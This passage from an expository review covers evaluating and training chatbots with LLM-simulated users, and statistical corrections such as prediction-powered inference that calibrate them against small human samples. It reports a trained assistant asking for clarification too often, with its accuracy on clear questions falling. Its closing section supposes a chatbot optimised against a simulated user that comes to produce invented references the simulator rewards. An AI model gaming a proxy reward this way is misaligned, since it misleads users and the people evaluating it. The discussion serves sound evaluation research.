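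Some of the gap between people and simulators may arise because the human participants are playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the customer alone had caused 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. A participant may forget the second of two requests because both come from someone else's instructions. A real customer is less likely to forget what they came for, but may change their mind or accept a substitute, which τ-bench counts as a failure. Agents could therefore succeed less often with participants playing customers than with actual customers, and the simulators' advantage could be smaller than it appears.

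Neither study used human customers to compare agents, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested a second agent, but only with simulated customers.

### Ranking tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena*, which covers nine assistants, provides better evidence on ranking. In 909 conversations, 107 people either worked through a maths problem with an assistant or wrote a document with its help, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o later simulated each person in a conversation with the same kind of assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated that conversation.

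The researchers compared a plain prompt with prompts that included a profile of the person. For tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and how often they asked for clarification. For writing, the best profile also covered their writing style and what they wanted in the document. The table gives rank correlations between human and simulated ratings. The middle row groups conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type.

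| What the correlation compares | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, profile | Writing, plain | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The headline result is in the middle row, where profiles clearly help. The last row matters more to a developer who wants to know which tutor is best, and there the plain prompt already did very well. With only nine assistants, its lead over the profile could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the profile improved the ranking.

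The simulated users' inaccurate ranking of the writing assistants is probably due more to the assistants' similar quality than to flaws in the simulation. People gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same average rating, between 8.45 and 8.82. The simulated users could identify the two weak models but couldn't reliably rank the rest.

Simulated users' ratings of single conversations matched people's ratings poorly in both tasks, as Kirk and colleagues also found for individual participants. A second person would also have been an unreliable guide to the first. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer.

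Across the 27 groups, GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. When a simulated user also replaced the person in the conversation, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70, which suggests that simulating the conversation added little error in tutoring and considerably more in writing.

These results favour simulation, which cost less than 3% as much as the human conversations. But GPT-4o extracted each simulated user's profile from the same conversation the simulation then had to match. The profile included the person's range of message lengths and, in some versions, what they did and didn't understand. A developer with a new product has no such conversations. The researchers then used stored profiles to rank 18 assistants, including models too new for the human study, but no study with people has confirmed that ranking.

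### Training on simulated continuations

A simulated user can also help to train an assistant whose quality people then judge. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants to ask useful questions instead of guessing what a user meant. Ordinary preference learning discourages this if it rewards each reply by itself, because a question looks less helpful than an answer. Their method rewards a reply for the conversation it leads to:

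1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. Two turns gave a good balance between results and cost.
3. A program scores each whole conversation by task success plus a language model's grade for engagement, minus a penalty for length.
4. The average score over the simulated continuations becomes the reply's reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

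This method samples whole conversations as trajectories and chooses the best one. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. An untrained assistant removes common words without asking, which the user didn't want. A grader that sees only the first reply prefers this answer, which looks complete. When the grade also covers how the conversation continues, asking about the user's requirements scores higher.

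Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. In the simulated writing task, the best-rated trained version scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity, against 46 for the untrained model and 62 for the prompted one. Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Although its training relied on an imperfect simulated user, the trained assistant raised people's satisfaction by 17.6% and shortened their work by 10.4% compared with the untrained model.

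The prompted assistant shows a limit of the simulation. In the simulated writing task, its conversations used about 12% fewer tokens than the untrained model's, so it looked more efficient. With people, the reported time savings imply that it took about 6% longer. Participants complained that it kept asking the same questions. A simulated user can answer a repeated question in a few tokens and without irritation, but a person has to stop, read it and type the answer again.

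This may also have made the trained assistant ask questions somewhat too often. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the untrained model, but its accuracy on clear questions, where it should have answered directly, fell from 90% to 72%. One participant objected to repeating information they had already given. The training still showed an overall benefit in the test with people, but participants judged the documents and conversations, not whether the assistant asked at the right times.

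### Simulated shoppers and live tests

Shopping tasks have outcomes that can be checked, but they also depend on personal taste. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people use Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks each, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. They then gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person, based on surveys about their background, personality, daily routine and shopping habits. These "digital twins" repeated the tasks on the real website.

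The paper reports an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect) for the twins' decisions to buy or not. This is almost no evidence of how well the twins represented their human counterparts, because every participant chose a product, so a program that always bought something would score 1. A twin picked the same product as its human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases, or one session in 80. Random pairs of people might match about as often. If each task had about 20 shoppers and 23% of them picked a product that someone else also picked, the rate would be between 1% and 5%.

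The twins also shopped differently. They held about as many exchanges with Rufus as people did (2.1 against 1.9) but opened more of the recommended products (1.9 against 1.2) and clicked on six times as many suggested questions. Their sequences of actions had little in common with those of the people they represented. People were more satisfied with their choices but also described frustrations the twins rarely mentioned, such as being shown clothes for the wrong gender. On most survey questions, including trust and helpfulness, the ratings didn't differ significantly, though a study with 40 pairs could easily miss a moderate difference.

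Companies usually decide between two versions of a page with an A/B test. They show each version to a random group of live customers and compare what the groups do. These customers pursue their own goals with their own money, so the results don't depend on role-play. AgentA/B replaces the customers with simulated users. According to Sun and colleagues, it showed that language-model agents can reproducibly detect usability improvements between interface versions. The agents could still be consistently wrong, which only a comparison with live tests would reveal.

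An advantage of a simulated A/B test over a simulated success rate is that a bias cancels out if it affects both versions equally. The twins' thorough browsing might not affect both equally. If one version puts good products behind an extra click, a simulated shopper who opens everything will still find them, while many people will buy something else or leave.

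## Checking a simulated user against a small human sample

If a simulated shopper favours one version of a page more than people do, a few hundred human judgements can reveal the bias, but thousands more simulated shoppers won't. When people and the simulated user judge some of the same cases, the average difference between their judgements estimates the bias. A researcher can then subtract that estimate from the simulated user's results on cases that no person has seen.

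### Correcting the simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, such as a win rate, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the simulated user's label and $Y$ is a person's, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first term is the average simulated label over $N$ comparisons, and the second is the average human-minus-simulated difference over $n$ other comparisons that both the person and the simulated user have judged. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

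Suppose a simulated user prefers a new chatbot to a reference system in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400 comparisons, the simulated user prefers the new chatbot 61% of the time and people prefer it 54%. The simulated user overstates the win rate by about 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 62 + (54 − 61) = 55%.

The sum can also be written as 54 + (62 − 61), which shows what the simulation contributes. The simulated user's result for the new chatbot is one point higher on the 10,000 comparisons than on the 400. This indicates that the 400 were slightly unfavourable to the new chatbot, so the human result goes up by one point. The simulated user's general tendency to overrate the new chatbot cancels out in the subtraction.

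How much the simulation helps depends on the variance of the estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With 10,000 simulated comparisons the first term is tiny, so the chance error depends almost entirely on how much the human-minus-simulated difference varies from case to case. If the two agree on 90% of the 400 comparisons, they disagree on 40. A 7-point gap means that only the simulated user preferred the new chatbot in 34 of these, and only people did in the other 6. The variance of the difference is then 0.10 − 0.07² = 0.095, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.6 points. Matching that without the simulated user would take about 950 human judgements.

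At 75% agreement the split is 64 and 36. The bias and the corrected win rate are the same as before, but the standard error is about 2.5 points, so using the 10,000 simulated comparisons is no better than using the 400 human judgements alone.

Adding more simulated comparisons doesn't help much in either case. At 90% agreement, an unlimited number would lower the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points, while another 400 human judgements would lower it to 1.2.

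The savings are also smaller than you might expect from the price of a simulated label. At the prices Dubois and colleagues paid for AlpacaFarm, roughly 30 cents for a human label and 0.6 cents for a simulated one, the corrected estimate at 90% agreement costs about $180, compared with $285 for the 950 human judgements it replaces. The best split at these prices is about 11 simulated comparisons for each human one, so the researcher needed fewer than 10,000 simulated comparisons. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to choose this split for surveys.

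### A weight for the simulated labels

Below about 75% agreement, the plain correction does worse than ignoring the simulated user. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every simulated label by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - \lambda f(X_j)\big)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is the plain correction, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the human average. In the example it equals 54 + λ(62 − 61). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the simulated labels are biased, because the weight multiplies the difference between the two simulated averages, which is zero in expectation.

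The weight that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated labels. Since $\rho^2$ can't be negative, the result can't be worse than the human average alone. A useless simulated user gets a weight of zero.

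| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error, in points | Equivalent human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, uncorrected | 62% | 0.5 | – |
| 400 human judgements alone | 54% | 2.5 | 400 |
| Plain correction, 90% agreement | 55% | 1.6 | 950 |
| Weighted, 90% agreement (λ = 0.79) | 54.8% | 1.5 | 1,060 |
| Plain correction, 75% agreement | 55% | 2.5 | 390 |
| Weighted, 75% agreement (λ = 0.49) | 54.5% | 2.2 | 520 |

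The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest standard error and is the furthest from what people prefer.

Real agreement can be lower than in either example. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. At that rate, if wins and losses were equally common, the plain correction would make an estimate from 400 human judgements only about as precise as an uncorrected one from 305. The weighted correction would make it about as precise as an uncorrected one from 460.

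A better simulated user may not add much more to the value of the human sample, because people disagree with each other too. The labellers in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey agreed with one another 73% of the time. A simulated user that agreed with each rater that often would still add only about a quarter to the sample's value.

The promise never to do worse also depends on a well-chosen weight, which the researcher usually has to estimate from the same human judgements. That estimate can be poor with only a few dozen judgements. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested corrections on Arena votes between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per rival, as the human sample. A win rate from so few votes has a standard error of 7 to 8 percentage points, and a simulated user with 68% agreement would reduce it by about half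 a point.

### How many people a language model is worth

The figure of 950 applies only when 400 people have judged the system being evaluated. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how many human respondents simulated ones are worth on a question that people have not yet been asked. Their method requires human answers to similar questions.

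They start from the fact that a confidence interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) narrows as simulated answers accumulate, but narrows around the simulated average. In one of their illustrations, 40% of people would answer yes and the simulated rate is 60%. With six answers or fewer the interval is too wide to be useful, and with 18 or more it excludes the truth. Between the two is a sample size that reflects how much the model really knows. They find it as follows:

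1. Collect questions for which human answers exist, and simulate many answers to each.
2. For a given number $k$, compute an interval for every question from its first $k$ simulated answers.
3. Count how often the interval misses the human average.
4. Take the largest $k$ for which the share of misses stays below a limit, at that size and at every smaller one.

For 95% intervals, the limit is 2.5%, half the nominal 5%, because the human average also comes from a sample. When an interval misses the true value, the human average falls on the far side of that value from the interval only about half the time, so the count can overlook up to half of the misses. An ordinary interval around a biased average contains the true value less than 95% of the time at any sample size, so Huang and colleagues also widen the intervals by a fixed factor and adjust the final number for the widening.

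They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. A model worth 58 people behaves as if it contained 58 randomly chosen people and passed each query to one of them. Querying it 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of what those 58 people think, but not of what the wider population thinks.

Their estimate of 58 is for GPT-4o on 385 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the US, and was the highest of the eight models they tried. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, each model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, 58 people give a margin of error of about 13 points and 20 people about 22. Neither sample is large enough to distinguish a chatbot that wins 55% of comparisons from one that wins half.

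These numbers apply only to a particular model, prompt, population and kind of question. Huang and colleagues didn't test comparisons between chatbots. Their guarantee holds on average across questions, so the model can be much further off on a few of them. The Pew results are public, and some may have been in the models' training data, which would make 58 too high.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more optimistic. In its political survey example, 123 simulated responses per condition can replace 100 human ones. But the calculation relies on a near-zero bias that the researcher first measured on 500 paired human and simulated responses, more than the 200 people the two-condition survey needed. The method reduces the number of human responses needed only if the bias stays near zero in later surveys.

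### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Correcting an average doesn't correct any single label. A researcher who wants to train a reward function on simulated labels needs to know whether the labels themselves are as good as another person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

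1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$. If so, the model beats that annotator.
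4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is made because a model costs less than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, the task closest to preference learning among the ten. There, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and did at least as well as a given expert on 77% of items, but with a plain prompt it beat none of the three experts. The dataset is hard to pass partly because it is small and has only about two annotators per item, so setting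 one annotator aside often leaves only one to compare against.

Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as "A is better", a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on the measure their test uses to compare models. That is sensible when each item has one right answer, but a simulated user built this way would poorly represent people in the minority.

The test requires the same annotators to label all the items, a condition many preference datasets can't meet. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The model passes if there is good evidence that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with step-by-step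 prompting, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to run AltRA-Test.

One dataset of small photographs had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

When the labels are preferences, passing the test can be very weak evidence that a model can stand in for human raters. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of their preference datasets fall below that. Human agreement was 0.12 for preferences between generated images and 0.04 for videos. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing a noisy human label with a random one makes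 little difference.

Even a judge that passes needs the correction, because it can agree with people as well as another person does and still favour one company's chatbot by several points. A failing judge can be useful in a corrected estimate if its labels correlate with people's.

### What the human sample has to represent

The basic version of prediction-powered inference assumes that the comparisons people judged and those they didn't are random draws from the same source. If the 400 comparisons are short questions and the 10,000 include long legal documents, the 7-point correction was measured on the wrong material. The correction also depends on who the raters are. Seshadri and colleagues found that a simulated customer matched speakers of African American English less well than speakers of Standard American English. A correction based on speakers of Standard American English wouldn't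 fix its errors about speakers of African American English.

Departures from random sampling can be harder to notice on websites that use earlier votes to decide which two chatbots to compare next. Most work on these corrections assumes that the votes don't affect the sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from data where they do.

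The simulated user must also be independent of the human sample. If a researcher adjusts the prompt until it fits the 400 human answers, the simulated user will differ little from humans on those 400 and more elsewhere. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of human judgements to adjust the prompt and another to measure the bias.

A correction also applies only to the systems that people judged. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators overrated ChatGPT and underrated the PPO model by about as much, so applying ChatGPT's correction to the PPO model would roughly double the error. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) defines the bias separately for each model. It uses the errors in earlier models' simulated scores to estimate how far off a new model's score might be, drawing on 280,737 Arena comparisons among 74 earlier models. This gives a usable range before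 people vote on the new model, as long as it resembles the earlier ones.

After a system is optimised against the simulated user, its answers no longer resemble those in the human sample. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain invented references, which the simulated user always prefers and people always reject. About four of the 400 checked comparisons would include one, so they account for only one point of the 7-point bias. Training the chatbot on the simulated user's preferences then raises the share of answers with invented references to 30%. If nothing else changes, the simulated win rate rises from 62% to 73%. Subtracting the original 7-point bias gives 66%, still with a small standard error, but the rate at which people prefer the chatbot has fallen from 55% to 39%.

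The formula is still valid here, because it estimated the average error on the old answers. A larger human sample before training would have measured that bias more precisely, but the estimate would have been just as wrong for the new answers.

The same effect occurs in a milder form when a developer chooses between finished systems. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that people would like equally well, and the simulated user's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. The prompt with the highest simulated score will then be overrated by an average of 5.6 points more than a typical one. A correction measured on the original prompt doesn't account for this, so the developer has to collect human judgements of the chosen prompt after choosing it. A trained chatbot likewise needs new human judgements after each round of training.
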